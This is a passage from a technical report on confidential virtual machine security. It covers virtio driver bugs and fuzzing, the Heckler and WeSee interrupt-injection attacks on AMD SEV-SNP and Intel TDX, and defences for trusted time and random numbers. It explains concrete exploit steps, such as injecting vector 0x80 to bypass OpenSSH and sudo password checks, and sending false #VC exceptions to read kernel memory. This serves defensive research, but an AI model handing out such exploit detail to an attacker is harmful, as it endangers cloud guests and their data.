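These bugs are less dangerous than the one in swiotlb. One causes a crash, which is outside the threat model. In the June bug, the driver writes a null pointer, so the attacker cannot choose the value, and using the bug to take control of the guest would be considerably harder than in VIA's attacks. Still, this driver is one of the five on Intel's allow-list, and developers had been trying to get this one number right since 2021.

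Wang's check in the shared code would probably have stopped the June bug. Mei's fix limits the length to the space the driver offered to the device, which is the number Wang wanted to record. Without that record, each driver has to recalculate the number from its settings, and the calculation can go wrong whenever somebody changes the settings.

### Intel's audit and fuzzing

Intel tested its own guest kernel more systematically. In *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Guest Linux Kernel Hardening Strategy*, Reshetova, Lengyel and colleagues set three conditions for considering the hardening complete: the guest contains only the code it needs, someone has audited every remaining path that takes input from the host, and a fuzzer has exercised each of those paths.

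To find the paths, they extended Smatch, a tool that analyses source code without running it, to mark every value that comes from the host and follow it through the kernel. Even after Intel had switched off everything it could, well over 1,500 places remained, which auditors checked by hand. They looked for values that influence where the kernel reads or writes memory, and for values, such as the time, that affect security in other ways.

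Smatch can miss reads from shared memory because they usually look like any other memory access, whereas reads from device registers go through functions with known names. Smatch can recognize the special conversion functions that virtio mostly uses for its queues, but it misses reads that bypass them. These missed reads were one reason for adding fuzzers.

The first, kAFL, concentrates on booting, when the kernel receives most of its input from the host. It stops the virtual machine at a chosen point, saves a snapshot and lets the kernel continue with altered input. When the kernel crashes, hangs or reaches the end of the chosen phase, kAFL restores the snapshot and tries again. Afterwards, a script compares the list from Smatch with the lines of code that ran, so the team can see which listed places the fuzzer never reached.

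The second, KF/x, targets shared memory. A modified hypervisor blocks the guest from reading its shared pages, so each attempt causes a fault that reveals where the kernel reads them. The hypervisor saves a snapshot whenever a fault occurs in a new context. KF/x then loads the snapshot on a machine running Xen, another hypervisor, replaces the contents of the shared page with its own data, and resumes the kernel. It records a finding if the kernel panics or if either of two sanitizers detects a memory error or undefined behaviour.

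### Bootloaders and other code beyond the driver

The guest's firmware and bootloader also read from virtual devices, often before the kernel starts. Google's engineers studied this for Android's protected KVM, which isolates virtual machines from the phone's operating system. Both bootloaders in these virtual machines are based on U-Boot and read their settings from a virtio disk.

Rodionov and Deacon report that U-Boot's virtio code had no protection against a malicious host. When U-Boot released a chain of descriptors, it read the index of the next entry from shared memory without checking that the index was within the table. An out-of-range index could lead it to memory that the attacker controlled, which it then treated as its own record of what to copy and where. This let the host write any data to any address. Google's engineers contributed patches that hardened this code, along with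 a way to fuzz it.

They also built fuzzers for Android's kernel, using the same kernel library as VIA. One of these fuzzers found a bad value that passed through a driver and caused a memory error elsewhere in the kernel. The fuzzer's virtio disk reported a block size of 3.9 billion bytes. The disk driver accepted this, and the general code for reading files turned it into a shift by 32 bits, for which C defines no result. On x86, the result was a block size of one byte. The kernel then divided a page of memory into more blocks than it had room to list, and wrote past the end of an array on its stack.

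The same thing can happen behind a network device. VirtFuzz, which feeds hostile input to Linux through virtio devices, found 31 bugs in wireless networking code, which a cloud guest can leave out.

Confidential VMs on servers use different firmware from Android's, but it does a similar job. Kleen and Reshetova write that in Intel's reference setup, the firmware loads the kernel from an unencrypted disk through virtio. Measuring the kernel reveals whether the host has replaced it, but does not help if the firmware's disk driver has a bug that the host can exploit before the measurement.

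### What a fuzzing campaign without findings shows

VIA usually triggered a driver's first bug within a minute, so if weeks of similar testing find no bugs in a driver, it probably no longer has the kind that random input quickly exposes.

Any further conclusion depends on how much of the code the fuzzer reached. If thousands of different inputs all take the kernel down the same few paths, the kernel may hardly depend on the data that the fuzzer is changing, in which case there is little to attack. Or something may have stopped the fuzzer early, such as a check that almost no random input passes, leaving the code after the check untested. The number of paths isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, so somebody would have to examine the code by hand, or compare the lines that ran with a list of places that take host input, as Intel does.

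VIA found bugs in every driver it tested except virtio_input and ne2k-pci, which drives an old network card. In the comparison with Agamotto, VIA reached only 1% of ne2k-pci's code. Hetzelt and colleagues suspected that drivers with such low coverage had failed during initialization, before doing much with the device. The absence of reported bugs in ne2k-pci is therefore almost no evidence that it is safe.

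A method can also miss some bugs even when its coverage is good. VIA runs only one kernel thread at a time and switches only when that thread pauses, so it can miss errors that depend on two threads interfering with each other. KF/x changes one page and follows the kernel for a limited distance, so it is unlikely to have found the virtio_net bug that VIA exploited, which does harm only after the device has failed to start and the host has removed it. The KVM Forum slides devote a page to initialization and cleanup bugs. No sanitizer detects a false but valid value, because it causes no memory error.

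A fuzzing campaign also tests only one version of the kernel. The December 2025 bug appeared because a developer resized a buffer and left an old check in place. Continuous fuzzing partly addresses this problem, which is why Google runs its Android fuzzers permanently. Reshetova and colleagues say their own work does not guarantee full security, and they consider a long period of use without reported problems better evidence than any number of bugs found by fuzzing. The network driver has done poorly by that standard, although its bugs were found only because people looked for them.

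### Consequences for the competing approaches

The evidence supports limiting guests to a short list of drivers, but it gives less reason to expect a hardened driver to stay hardened. Owners therefore have to keep up with kernel fixes, though the launch measurement lets a verifier withhold secrets from a guest kernel with a known driver bug. The KVM Forum slides sum up the situation as "Constant vigilance required". They also propose hardening more devices, such as SCSI disks and sound cards, each of which would add another driver to watch.

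The results are more encouraging for a trusted layer, mainly because COCONUT-SVSM and much of OpenHCL are written in Rust. Of VIA's 27 high-severity bugs, 22 were out-of-bounds accesses or errors in freeing memory. Rust's compiler and runtime checks prevent most errors of both kinds or turn them into a crash. However, code that accesses shared memory directly has to bypass some of Rust's protections, a false but valid value is as harmful in Rust as in C, and OpenHCL includes a Linux kernel with its own C code. Nobody has yet published a campaign like VIA's against a paravisor, so the benefit remains an expectation.

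AWS Nitro Enclaves largely avoid the problem because the parent instance cannot pose as a device, and so could not carry out any of VIA's three attacks. AWS's own hypervisor could, but enclave customers have agreed to trust it. Trusted physical devices offer a similar trade-off for disks and network cards, since the customer has to trust the device.

The bugs also weaken one argument for leaving the host out of the measurement, which is that private memory stays secret whatever the host runs. The hardware still stops the host from reading private memory directly, but a host that can exploit a driver bug can make the guest kernel read it on the host's behalf. Until the owner installs the fix, whether that memory stays secret depends on whether an attacker controls the host.

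## Can the host be allowed to deliver interrupts and exceptions?

A guest whose drivers have no bugs still has to take its interrupts from the host. In April 2024, researchers at ETH Zurich published two attacks, Heckler and WeSee, in which a malicious hypervisor sends the guest an interrupt that no device or program caused. The guest kernel runs the matching handler, which changes registers or memory in a way that helps the attacker. On SEV-SNP, the attacks let the researchers log in with a wrong password, read encryption keys and open a root shell.

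The researchers' website, Ahoi Attacks (2024), explains that Heckler exploits handlers written when a guest could still trust its hypervisor. WeSee exploits a newer handler that exists only because of confidential VMs.

### Interrupts, exceptions and vectors

An interrupt makes a processor pause its current program to deal with an event, such as a timer running out or a disk finishing a read. An exception does the same for an event that the program itself caused, such as a division by zero. On x86 processors, each has a number from 0 to 255, called its vector. The processor uses the vector to find the handler in a table that the kernel set up at boot. Vectors 0 to 31 are for exceptions, and the kernel assigns most of the others to devices and timers.

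Programs can also trigger some vectors deliberately. On Linux, 32-bit programs traditionally make system calls with an instruction that triggers vector 0x80 (128 in decimal).

Each handler relies on an assumption about what triggered it. The handler for vector 0, for example, runs as if the interrupted program had just divided by zero.

A virtual machine needs interrupts from its host. Linux depends on regular timer interrupts to switch between programs, and virtio devices use interrupts to report finished requests. Physical interrupts go to the hypervisor first. It works out which virtual machine and virtual processor each one is for, and injects a virtual interrupt there. The guest's handler then acknowledges the interrupt to a virtual interrupt controller, the APIC.

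In *Heckler*, Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues (2024) tried injecting all 256 vectors from a hostile host into guests with default settings. SEV-SNP delivered every one, and 12 visibly affected the running program. TDX blocked the exception range except for the non-maskable interrupt, which the host has to request through the TDX module. Of the remaining vectors, only 0x80 affected the program.

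The researchers found nothing to exploit in Arm CCA. It divides events into four classes and lets the host inject only the two used for ordinary interrupts. A trusted monitor filters out the rest. Arm also has no interrupt for system calls.

### The channel for emulated instructions

Some instructions need the host's help, such as CPUID or an access to an emulated device's registers. Because the hypervisor can no longer read the guest's registers, AMD added an exception called #VC (VMM Communication, vector 29), which lets the guest kernel choose what to reveal:

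1. The guest executes an instruction that needs the host. The processor raises #VC inside the guest and records a code for the reason.
2. The guest kernel's #VC handler looks up the code and copies only the necessary registers into a shared page, the Guest-Hypervisor Communication Block (GHCB).
3. The handler performs a VM exit. The hypervisor reads the request from the GHCB and writes its answer there.
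4. The handler copies the answer into the interrupted program's saved registers and moves the program on to its next instruction.

This works without changes to applications. *WESEE* (Schlüter, Sridhara and colleagues, 2024) reports that the handler in Linux 6.7-rc4 dealt with 19 kinds of event, 10 of which copied data between guest and host.

Intel's equivalent is #VE, on vector 20. The guest's handler gets the reason from the TDX module and then sends its request to the host with a TDVMCALL. This call goes through the module, which passes the host only the registers the guest has selected. TDX does not let the host inject vector 20 or directly control the details that the module reports. On SEV-SNP the host could inject vector 29 and choose the reason code, which made WeSee possible.

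### Heckler

The handler for vector 0x80 reads a system call number from the eax register, runs that call and puts the result back in eax. If the host injects the vector, the handler does the same, even though the interrupted program made no system call. The program then continues with a different value in eax.

This is dangerous because functions usually return their results in that register. When an attacker enters a wrong password, a function in the OpenSSH server returns 0. If vector 0x80 arrives at that moment, the kernel interprets the 0 as a request for system call 0, which programs are not supposed to make directly, and returns the error code −4. OpenSSH treats any value other than 0 as a correct password, so it lets the attacker in.

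The attack on sudo, the program that lets a user act as root, changes the result of a check for blank passwords. Sudo then grants root access without asking for a password. The attacker first needs an ordinary user's shell, but can get one through the attack on OpenSSH.

The interrupt has to arrive between the function's return and the check of its result. The host cannot see the guest's instructions, but it manages the guest's memory and can observe which pages the guest executes. The host can learn to recognize the right moment by studying copies of the same virtual machine beforehand.

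Heckler can also use the vectors that Linux turns into signals, which are notifications to a program. For example, a false arithmetic error makes Linux send SIGFPE. If the program has no handler, the kernel terminates it, which gives the host no new power. But some programs catch the signal and continue with a substitute value.

| Target | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSH password login | 44.71% success with one injection | Always succeeded, with a waiting loop added to the program |
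| sudo | Always succeeded with one injection | Always succeeded, with a waiting loop added |
| Neural network in C | 41.6% success; an activation function always returned 1, which biased training | Not possible, because TDX blocks the vector |
| Java statistics library | Ignored new data after 240 injections, with a waiting loop added | Not possible |
| Julia text-analysis package | Reported the worst similarity score after 2 injections, with a waiting loop added | Not possible |

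The SEV-SNP login results are strong evidence because Schlüter and colleagues used a production AMD EPYC 9124 processor and the sudo program that came with Ubuntu 23.10. The OpenSSH attack failed more than half the time because the host could not always identify the right pages. But a wrong guess either has no effect or crashes an OpenSSH process that then restarts, so an attacker could probably try again.

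The TDX results show less because the added loops kept the programs waiting at the vulnerable point, so the researchers never had to time the interrupt. They had limited access to a pre-production TDX machine and did not try to solve the timing problem. In March 2024, they confirmed that a production Intel processor delivered the injected vector.

The signal attacks depend on unusual programs. The researchers wrote the neural network's signal handler themselves, and for most of the other signals they found no programs with handlers worth attacking. Turning off password logins would remove the OpenSSH check that Heckler exploits, but many other programs make security decisions by testing whether a function returned 0.

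### WeSee

WeSee sends the guest a #VC for an instruction that the guest never executed. Linux's handler relied on the reason code, so the host could choose which copy the handler performed. If the code indicated a call to the hypervisor, the handler copied the register rax to the GHCB and then overwrote rax with the host's answer. If the code indicated a device write, the handler copied data out of the guest, and if it indicated a device read, the handler copied data into the guest.

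The #VC handler performed some checks, but it always finished by moving the interrupted code past one instruction. The host could send another #VC while the handler was running, so a series of false exceptions could make the handler skip its own checks and use an address the host chose. This let the host read or write any kernel memory, 8 bytes at a time.

| Target | Effect | False #VCs | Approximate time |
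|---|---|---|---|
| NGINX web server that leaves TLS encryption to the kernel | The host obtained the session keys, and the researchers decrypted recorded traffic | 288 | 6 seconds |
| Linux firewall that blocked all traffic | The host replaced the filtering code, and the guest answered network requests | 238 | 2.6 seconds |
| Kernel code for incoming network messages | The host planted code that opened a root shell | 2,891 | 11 seconds |

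Schlüter and colleagues ran these attacks on the same processor model as Heckler, with a guest kernel that AMD recommended for SEV-SNP. The attacks needed no waiting loops, and the only kernel defences they had to overcome were address randomization and the write protection on kernel code. The host must know exactly which kernel the guest runs, because the attack depends on which functions lie on which pages, but a host that loads the kernel itself has this information.

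Each read took 34 false exceptions, and the host managed about nine reads per second. Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take about five months, but a 32-byte encryption key takes only four reads, and an attacker with a root shell is not bound by that rate.

Other software inside the guest made similar mistakes. The handler in COCONUT-SVSM checked that the interrupted instruction could cause a #VC, but not that it matched the reason code. The researchers corrupted a program's registers by sending the code for CPUID during an access to an I/O port. Google's Oak project did not check the instruction, and patched its handler after the researchers reported the problem. Enarx, another open-source project, was safe because it accepted only the code for CPUID and confirmed that the instruction was CPUID.

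Rust could not prevent the mistake in COCONUT-SVSM, because the handler did what its code specified. The SVSM was less exposed than Linux mainly because it handled only three kinds of event.

### Fixes in the guest kernel

Linux developers first dealt with vector 0x80 by disabling support for 32-bit programs by default in TDX and SEV guests (Kirill Shutemov, *x86/coco*). In Linux 6.7 they added a more precise check, which Gleixner (2023) describes in *x86/entry*. The APIC records which interrupts the processor is handling. An external interrupt on vector 0x80 appears in this record, but a program's own system call does not, so the kernel panics if it finds the vector there.

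This check is reliable on TDX, because the host cannot alter the record. Shutemov therefore turned 32-bit support back on for TDX guests, in a patch that openSUSE also distributes. On SEV-SNP, the host can bypass the record by injecting an interrupt through a field in the virtual machine's control block. Linux left 32-bit support off by default there, according to Phoronix's *Linux Dealing With x86 32-bit Software Security Issue For Intel TDX*. Linux developers also planned to add the fixes to supported older kernels, back to version 6.0. Leaving 32-bit support off affects SEV owners little unless they still run 32-bit programs.

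The vectors that raise signals are harder to handle in software. The kernel might have to repeat a calculation to tell whether an arithmetic error was genuine. The August 2024 conference slides for *Heckler* list these vectors as still unfixed on SEV-SNP.

To counter WeSee, AMD wrote a Linux patch that makes the #VC handler compare the interrupted instruction with the reason code. This is straightforward for instructions such as CPUID, which have only one purpose. But device accesses use the same "mov" instructions as ordinary memory accesses, so the handler must also check whether the address belongs to a device.

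Schlüter and colleagues, who helped to improve the patch, found that it still leaked 8 bytes. The handler copied the contents of a register to the GHCB before it finished checking, so the host could read them even if the guest then shut itself down. WeSee could originally obtain far more, but 8 bytes could be a quarter of an encryption key.

The researchers wanted the processor to block such exceptions, since a hypervisor has no legitimate reason to inject #VC. AMD regarded the problem as a bug in Linux. Linux's handler certainly had a bug, but the number of separate projects that got the check wrong supports the researchers' case for a hardware fix. TDX guests were safe from WeSee even though Linux's #VE handler had no such check either.

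### Restricted and alternate injection

SEV-SNP processors already had two optional modes that limit what the host can inject. In restricted injection, the host can inject only one exception, #HV (vector 28). The host puts the number of the actual interrupt in a queue in shared memory, and the guest's #HV handler reads it.

This lets the guest reject an interrupt, but the guest has to do the filtering itself. Schlüter and colleagues found no filtering rules in AMD's documentation or early software. A host could still put 0x80 in the queue, and a guest that accepted every interrupt number would run the system-call handler as before.

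Restricted injection also creates a new problem for the kernel, because #HV can arrive even when the kernel has turned interrupts off for a delicate operation, or while the handler is still processing an earlier #HV. Linux developers objected to Microsoft's patches for this mode because a second #HV at the wrong time could corrupt the handler's stack.

With alternate injection, a trusted layer at the guest's highest privilege level handles the host's requests. This layer runs in restricted mode and emulates an APIC for the guest kernel. The kernel receives ordinary interrupts, and the host cannot inject anything into it directly.

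Melody Wang's *Alternate Injection*, posted on 29 July 2026, is a series of seven patches that let a Linux guest use this mode with an SVSM. One patch lets the guest configure which vectors the hypervisor may use, providing the filter that Schlüter and colleagues had found missing. The mode also needs a host that can run an SVSM, and the KVM patches for that were still under review in July.

Speed may also be a problem. Schlüter and colleagues cite an earlier system that ran the guest's operating system beneath a trusted layer on AMD processors. That system reduced the throughput of databases and a web server by 57% to 85%, and they expected interrupt filtering to reduce throughput further.

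### Secure AVIC

A newer AMD feature, Secure AVIC, does the filtering in hardware. Upadhyay (2025), in *AMD*, describes how a Linux guest uses it. The guest sets aside one page of memory for each virtual processor to hold the state of that processor's APIC, including one bit for each of the 256 interrupt vectors. When the host requests an interrupt, the processor delivers it only if the guest has set the corresponding bit. A separate bit controls non-maskable interrupts.

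The guest should let the host deliver only the vectors it needs to, such as those for devices, and not those that the guest's own processors use to signal each other. To send one of those signals, the guest writes directly to the receiving processor's page and asks the host only to notify that processor. KVM has a faster method, but it depends on the host injecting the signal, so a patch that Lendacky (2026) reviewed in *x86/kvm* turns it off under Secure AVIC.

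When AMD announced the feature in November 2023, there was too little documentation for Schlüter and colleagues to tell whether it would stop WeSee. The list Upadhyay describes also covers the exception range, so a guest can refuse vector 29 as well as 0x80 and the vectors that raise signals. This would bring SEV-SNP close to TDX's default handling of exceptions and give the guest more control over the remaining vectors.

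Linux 6.18 added guest support for Secure AVIC, according to *History log of /linux/arch/x86/kernel/apic/x2apic_savic.c*. Host support in KVM is again behind, and on 8 July 2026 Naveen Rao of AMD was still circulating it as a request for comments, in a third version with 27 patches. One patch stops KVM from emulating the PC's original interrupt controller for these guests, because the host can no longer inject that device's interrupts.

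Secure AVIC requires support from both the guest and the host, so the patches have to work around older hardware. In July 2026, a guest running Linux 6.18 had the necessary code, but a cloud using KVM without AMD's additional patches could not offer the feature.

An owner can at least check whether a guest has this protection. The host turns on restricted injection, alternate injection or Secure AVIC by setting a bit in each virtual processor's starting state. The launch measurement covers that state, so a verifier can reject a guest that started without the expected mode.

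### What the clouds said in 2024

SC Media reported in 2024 that Heckler did not affect Microsoft Azure or Amazon's EC2, but AWS planned to patch Amazon Linux, its own Linux distribution. Azure may be unaffected because Microsoft's paravisor filters interrupts before they reach the guest kernel.

The statement's meaning for EC2 is less clear. Heckler requires a malicious hypervisor, and AWS asks its customers to trust the Nitro Hypervisor. If EC2 was unaffected only because AWS's hypervisor doesn't send false interrupts, that reassures customers who trust AWS, but not those who chose SEV-SNP so that they wouldn't have to. Controlling the parent instance of a Nitro Enclave would not by itself let an attacker send the enclave false interrupts, because the enclave gets its interrupts from the hypervisor.

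### Timing and single-stepping

A list of permitted vectors does not control when an interrupt arrives. The host can delay a disk's interrupt, send it when the disk has done nothing, or send many at once. A well-written driver can check the device's queue and ignore a spurious interrupt. Timer interrupts are harder to handle because the host emulates the timer even under Secure AVIC. If they arrive late or too often, they can disturb the guest's scheduling and anything else that depends on them.

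The host can also interrupt a guest without injecting anything. It sets a physical timer that forces a VM exit, because otherwise one guest could keep the physical processor forever. The guest kernel runs no handler and normally doesn't detect the exit. Filters for injected interrupts don't apply to these exits.

If the host sets this timer precisely enough, it can stop the guest after every instruction, which is called single-stepping. Schlüter and colleagues describe SEV-Step, a tool that does this on SEV-SNP using timer interrupts, page faults and measurements of the processor's caches. Their own attacks used parts of the tool but did not need single-stepping. Single-stepping would have let them target more programs, including those in which the relevant functions share a page.

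Single-stepping makes side channels much more precise, though it does not itself reveal the guest's registers or memory. The host can measure the caches or read the processor's performance counters after each instruction, and may be able to tell which path the program took at a branch that depends on a secret key.

For SGX, Intel's older technology for protecting single programs, researchers developed an extension called AEX-Notify. It alerts the protected program to an interruption so that the program can take countermeasures before continuing. The style of cryptographic code that protects Nitro Enclaves against attacks through shared caches also helps here, but few programs outside cryptography are written that way.

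## Can the guest trust its clock and its random numbers?

A guest needs the date to reject expired certificates and unpredictable numbers to create encryption keys. An ordinary virtual machine gets both largely from its host. A confidential VM cannot check the values its host supplies, so it needs sources the host does not control. Current processors provide such sources for elapsed time and randomness, but not for the date.

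### Where a guest gets the time

Every x86 processor has a timestamp counter (TSC) that rises at a constant rate. At 2.4 GHz, 2.4 billion ticks make one second. A program reads the counter with the RDTSC instruction, usually without involving the host.

A hypervisor can still change what the guest reads, by intercepting the instruction or by having the processor scale the counter and add an offset. This is useful when a virtual machine moves to a server with a different clock rate, but it also lets a malicious hypervisor make time run backwards or far too fast (Dadhania, 2023, *Secure TSC for AMD SEV-SNP guests*).

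KVM offers its guests a paravirtual clock called kvmclock. The host writes a reference reading of the TSC, the time at that reading and a multiplier into a shared page, and the guest calculates

time = reference time + (current TSC − reference TSC) × multiplier

With kvmclock, the host supplies every value except the current TSC, so it controls the time the guest computes even if the hardware protects the TSC. The host also supplies the guest's boot date in a second structure. Nitro Enclaves can safely use kvmclock because their owners trust the hypervisor.

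The guest can also read several emulated timers and a battery-backed clock, all of which exist only in host software, and it can request the time from a server on the network.

| Source | What it provides | SEV-SNP | TDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSC | Elapsed time | Host can change it unless Secure TSC is on | Host cannot change it |
| kvmclock | Elapsed time and date | Host can set, slow or step it | Same |
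| Emulated timers | Wake-up calls and elapsed time | Host can make them late, early or irregular | Same |
| Real-time clock | Date | Host can set it | Same |
| Authenticated network time | Date | Host can delay or block replies but not alter them | Same |

Timers remain a problem even with a protected counter. According to Kleen and Reshetova, when a TDX guest sets its deadline timer, the request goes to the host, which runs its own timer and injects an interrupt when it expires. If the host is late, the guest can detect this from the TSC, but only once it is running again.

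Measuring a timer's frequency at boot does not help the guest. Borislav Petkov, who co-maintains Linux's x86 code, asked whether this would be safer than reading the value the host reports. Christopherson replied in *x86/tsc* that the host could easily tell when the guest had finished booting and change the frequency then.

### TDX's virtual counter and AMD's Secure TSC

In a TDX guest, the TDX module guarantees that the time-stamp counter (TSC) never runs backwards and stays synchronized across all of the guest's processors. The guest can read the counter's frequency from a CPUID value that the module also guarantees. Intel changed the guest kernel to prefer that value to an older one that the host could supply.

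Linux normally runs a watchdog that compares the TSC with another clock and abandons the TSC if they disagree. In a confidential VM, the host can alter the other clock but not the TSC, so Intel turned the watchdog off for TDX guests. Otherwise the kernel might fall back to counting timer interrupts, and the host could change the guest's time by sending more or fewer of them.

SEV-SNP offers similar protection through Secure TSC, which the host has to turn on. It works as follows:

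1. The host chooses a frequency for the guest's counter and passes it to the PSP in the launch command. By default this is the server's own frequency.
2. Early in the boot, the guest asks the PSP for its scale and offset. The host relays the messages, but Linux kernel's *x86/sev* explains that authenticated encryption protects each one.
3. The guest writes the two values into the starting state of each additional processor before that processor runs.
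4. From then on, the processor applies this scale and offset whenever the guest executes RDTSC, without a VM exit.

The host's choice in step 1 is fairly harmless because the guest can read the resulting frequency from a register that the host cannot intercept, as Dadhania describes in a KVM patch. The value still has to be accurate, since an error of 0.1% would put a clock off by 86 seconds a day. A later Linux fix, *x86/sev*, corrected the guest's calculation with a factor that the PSP supplies. According to Dadhania in *x86/sev*, the guest's counter still moves forward if the host tampers with the physical processor's counter.

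### Linux support in 2026

AMD's processors have had Secure TSC since the Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP, but Linux took years to support it. Developers accepted the guest code in January 2025, and host support followed in Linux 6.18. According to the KVM pull request for that release, the feature stops the host from tampering with the TSC frequency after the guest launches.

During the review, Dave Hansen of Intel asked why anyone would want an insecure TSC. Nikunj Dadhania answered in *Add Secure TSC support for SNP guests* that all SEV-SNP features are optional and that the host's virtual machine software selects them. A guest owner who wants Secure TSC therefore has to check for it.

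A trusted counter also doesn't help if the kernel reads a different clock. Kleen and Reshetova warn that KVM guests use kvmclock by default, and tell owners to disable it with the kernel command-line option "no-kvmclock". Sean Christopherson of Google has been trying to fix this in the kernel. His *x86* patch series grew from 16 patches in early 2025 to 41 by May 2026, when an automated reviewer found several serious flaws in it. David Woodhouse tried that version on an ordinary guest and expected the kernel to ignore kvmclock, but it used kvmclock for about 23 milliseconds during boot before switching to the TSC. Christopherson agreed that this was not ideal but wanted to reach a "not-awful state" first.

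A sixth version, with 51 patches, followed in August. One patch, described in *x86/paravirt* (Christopherson, 2026), makes TDX guests and SEV-SNP guests with Secure TSC refuse a paravirtual clock for scheduling. Christopherson considers the security benefit largely theoretical, because a hostile host could at most disturb the guest's scheduling in some odd or predictable way, and gives speed as the more important reason. That seems fair for the scheduler's clock, but the clock that programs use to check dates is a more serious concern.

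### A certificate and a clock set back 90 days

Suppose that on 1 December 2026 a guest connects to a server that holds customer records. The server's certificate was valid from 5 August to 3 November. On 20 October a thief stole the certificate's private key, and the owner revoked the certificate the next day. The thief is now colluding with the operator of the guest's host.

The host sets the guest's clock back 90 days, to 2 September, and directs the connection to the thief's server. By the guest's clock, the certificate is 28 days old and has 62 days left. If the guest requests a list of revoked certificates, the host can return one that the certificate authority signed on 31 August, valid for a week. The signature is genuine, the list appears to be two days old, and it doesn't include the stolen certificate because the theft happened later. The guest accepts the connection and sends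 its data to the thief.

TLS works as designed here, so stronger encryption would not help. A simple partial defence is for the guest to refuse any date earlier than the day the owner built its image. If that was 15 November, the guest would reject 2 September, and the host could not set the clock back far enough to make the certificate look valid. The build date is part of the measured image, so the host cannot change it unnoticed. But once an image has been in use for a year, the host can still set the clock back by up to a year.

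### Network time through a hostile host

Kleen and Reshetova recommend getting the date from a remote server that authenticates its replies, and using the TSC to measure the time elapsed since then. Without such a server, a TDX guest takes the date from the emulated real-time clock, which Intel had not hardened.

The Network Time Protocol usually runs without authentication, so a host could rewrite the server's replies. Network Time Security (NTS), an internet standard from 2020, adds authentication. The client first opens a TLS connection to agree on keys with the server. It then sends ordinary time requests, each with a fresh random identifier, and accepts only a reply that repeats the identifier and carries a valid authentication code.

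When the guest first connects over NTS, it must already know the date to check the time server's certificate. A host with a stolen, expired certificate for the time server could therefore repeat the trick above.

Google's Roughtime protocol avoids this. The client already holds the server's long-term public key, which the owner can put in the measured image. The client sends a random number, and the server signs a reply that covers that number, the time and a margin of error. A client can also ask several servers in turn, making each request depend on the previous reply. If the times contradict the order of the requests, the signed replies prove that a server was wrong. Roughtime is accurate only to within seconds, which is ample for checking certificates.

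Both protocols stop the host from changing the time in a reply, but the host still decides when the reply arrives. If the guest measures a round trip of length *d* and the server reports time *S*, the true time on arrival is between *S* and *S* + *d*. A client usually assumes the middle, *S* + *d*/2, so it can be wrong by up to *d*/2, or 20 milliseconds for a 40-millisecond round trip. If the host delays the reply by 10 minutes, the guest's clock ends up about 5 minutes slow. Delaying the request instead makes the clock about 5 minutes fast.

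The guest can defend itself by rejecting any reply that takes longer than, say, one second, but only if it measures the round trip with a clock the host cannot slow. On an SEV-SNP guest without Secure TSC, the host could make a 10-minute delay look like 40 milliseconds. Secure TSC therefore also helps the guest get the date right, although it does not supply the date itself.

*Securing Time in Untrusted Operating Systems with TimeSeal* (Anwar, Garcia and colleagues, 2019) dealt with the same kind of delay in SGX. It showed that an operating system could still attack the time sources available to an SGX program. The TimeSeal prototype measured time to less than a millisecond, compared with one second for Intel's own trusted time service, and kept the error to milliseconds under attack.

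The host can also block every reply. A guest that has just booted should then refuse to do anything that depends on the date. This is a denial of service, which is out of scope. A guest that has had one good reply can continue on its counter for a long time, because a drift of 50 parts per million adds up to about 4 seconds a day.

Pausing is harder to defend against. Asad and colleagues list pausing and resuming a guest among the things a hypervisor can do. If a program checks a certificate at 11:59 and the host pauses the guest for an hour, the program continues at 12:59 with an hour-old result. The program can detect the gap only if it reads the counter again. If an action must not happen late, the party at the other end should check the time too.

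Both protocols also depend on the guest's random numbers. If the host could predict the number in tomorrow's request, it could get a signed reply today and deliver it tomorrow, and the guest's clock would be a day slow.

### Where random numbers come from

Linux mixes unpredictable data from many sources into a pool and generates random numbers from it. An attacker who knows everything that went into the pool can calculate those numbers. If only 20 bits were unknown, a computer could quickly try all of the roughly one million possibilities, but with 256 unknown bits the search is infeasible.

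The kernel's traditional sources are poor ones in a confidential VM:

- Interrupt timing is the default source. On a physical machine, nobody can predict to the nanosecond when a disk will finish a read. In a virtual machine, the host delivers the interrupts, so it can choose or record their timing.
- Virtio-rng is an emulated device that hands the guest random bytes. The host produced those bytes and can keep a copy.
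- A saved seed is a file of random data that the guest stores at shutdown and reads at the next boot. Disk encryption hides its contents, but the host can restore an older copy. A seed built into an image is the same for every guest that starts from it.
- A bootloader can also pass a seed to the kernel. Kleen and Reshetova advise owners not to count it as random.

The hardware that produces the output of the processor's RDRAND and RDSEED instructions is inside the trusted computing base. RDRAND returns numbers from a generator that the processor reseeds regularly. RDSEED gives more direct access to the underlying physical noise and is meant for seeding other generators. Each instruction sets a flag showing whether it succeeded.

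### Seeding from RDRAND

Linux already used RDRAND when it was available, but until 2024 a guest could boot without it. Jason Donenfeld, who maintains the kernel's random number generator, proposed in *x86/coco* to require it for confidential guests. He argued that hardly any use of a confidential VM makes sense without working cryptography, which needs random numbers. A malicious host can observe or modify nearly every other input, so RDRAND is the only source left. On an ordinary machine, the kernel can recover from a broken RDRAND by collecting randomness elsewhere. A confidential VM has no such fallback, and Donenfeld called a broken RDRAND there catastrophic.

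The patch makes the guest collect 256 bits from RDRAND early in the boot and panic if it can't. A host that hides the instruction therefore only prevents the guest from starting. Donenfeld was less concerned about a failure after boot, because a pool that has received 256 unknown bits remains unpredictable.

He also put the change in the code for confidential platforms rather than in the random number generator. Any driver may add data to the pool, and even worthless data cannot weaken it. For the same reason, virtio-rng is harmless as long as the guest does not rely on it.

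Maintainers accepted the patch on 4 April 2024, during the Linux 6.9 cycle. The reviewers included Reshetova and Ts'o, who had been on opposite sides of the driver dispute a year earlier. The patch received the identifier CVE-2024-35875, and a Red Hat engineer prepared a version for the company's older kernel.

The guest's random numbers now depend on one piece of hardware, which could be backdoored or faulty. An owner who fears a backdoor gains little by avoiding RDRAND, since the same manufacturer makes the memory encryption and signs the attestation reports. Accidental faults are a more practical concern, because the panic catches a generator that reports failure but not one that reports success and returns bad numbers.

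### AMD's RDSEED fault

AMD (2025) disclosed on 23 October that the RDSEED instruction on its Zen 5 processors, including the EPYC 9005 server processors, could return zero far more often than chance allows while signalling success. The flaw, CVE-2025-62626, affected the 16-bit and 32-bit forms of the instruction but not the 64-bit form. AMD rated its severity 7.2 out of 10.

The fault became public on the Linux kernel mailing list before AMD had published anything. AMD released new microcode for the EPYC 9005 on 28 October and planned firmware updates for late November. In the meantime, it suggested using the 64-bit form of RDSEED, hiding the instruction from software, or treating every zero as a failure and retrying.

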